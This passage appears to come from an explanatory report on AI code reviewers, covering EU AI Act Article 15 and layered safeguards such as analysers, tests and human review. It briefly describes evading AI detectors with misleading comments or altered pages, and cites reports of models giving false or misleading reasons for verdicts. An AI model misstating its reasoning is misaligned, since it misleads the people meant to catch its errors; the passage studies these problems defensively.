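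Article 15 probably does not apply to an ordinary code reviewer, because the Act does not appear to class one as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in which stand-alone systems can be high-risk, which include biometrics, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not code review. Within critical infrastructure, the category covers only safety components, and *Recital 55* of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Draft Commission guidelines from 2026 apply this exclusion to a system that monitors an energy grid's networks for cyberattacks, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The exclusion also seems to cover a tool that only searches a grid operator's code for security flaws, although the recital does not mention code reviewers.

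The same tool could fall under Article 15 if it were sold as a way to rate programmers by the defects in their code. Faegre Drinker (2026), also a law firm, explains that AI intended to monitor or evaluate performance at work counts as high-risk. The reason would be this use, not the tool's security verdicts. The Act also covers safety components of certain regulated products, but a reviewer normally helps to develop a product without becoming part of it.

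Even for clearly high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for separate standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. The one on accuracy and robustness is still listed as a draft in the catalogue entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute.

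### Safeguards that do not depend on invariance

A project can also arrange its checks so that a single changed verdict is not enough to let a flaw through. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that organisations that trust models in high-stakes settings may need more than adversarial testing, and Article 15 lists redundancy as one way to achieve robustness.

Conventional analysers are an obvious second check. Most of their rules ignore comments and the meaning of names, so misleading words have little effect on them, although their results can be inconsistent for other reasons. How much an analyser adds depends on how many flaws it catches that the AI reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws and the analyser misses 50 percent. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 10 percent. If the analyser misses everything the reviewer misses, the figure stays at 20 percent.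 An auditor can measure the overlap by running both tools on the same pairs.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If the reviewer flags 10 percent of sound changes and the analyser 5 percent, people may have to look at up to 15 percent of sound changes.

Tests depend on what a program does, so a valid rewrite can't change the result of a test that observes only preserved behaviour. If an analyst or an AI agent finds an input that crashes the program, the project can keep it as a test that anyone can rerun, and refuse to merge the change until the crash is gone. The crash remains evidence of a flaw whatever a reviewer later concludes. It is harder to check whether a reviewer was right to give no warning, but a proof about the program itself, such as those that Claude wrote for open-source libraries, can rule out particular kinds of flaw.

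Projects can still require human review where the stakes justify it. On GitHub, for example, a project could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but require a person to review code that handles passwords. Sun and colleagues studied only automated detectors, without human reviewers or conventional analysis, so their low joint scores don't show how many flaws would get past all these checks together.

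People can't read everything, so some systems send them only the cases the model is uncertain about. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing websites that passes such cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, researchers identified 100 in which someone had altered a page to evade detection, using simple edits such as cropping or blurring an image. This arrangement works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong, because a flawed change that an AI code reviewer confidently approves would not be sent to a person.

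There is little evidence on how well these safeguards work together in practice. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the use of such models in everyday development workflows as underexplored. It also notes frequent reports of models giving false or misleading reasons for their verdicts, which could mislead the person meant to catch the reviewer's mistakes.
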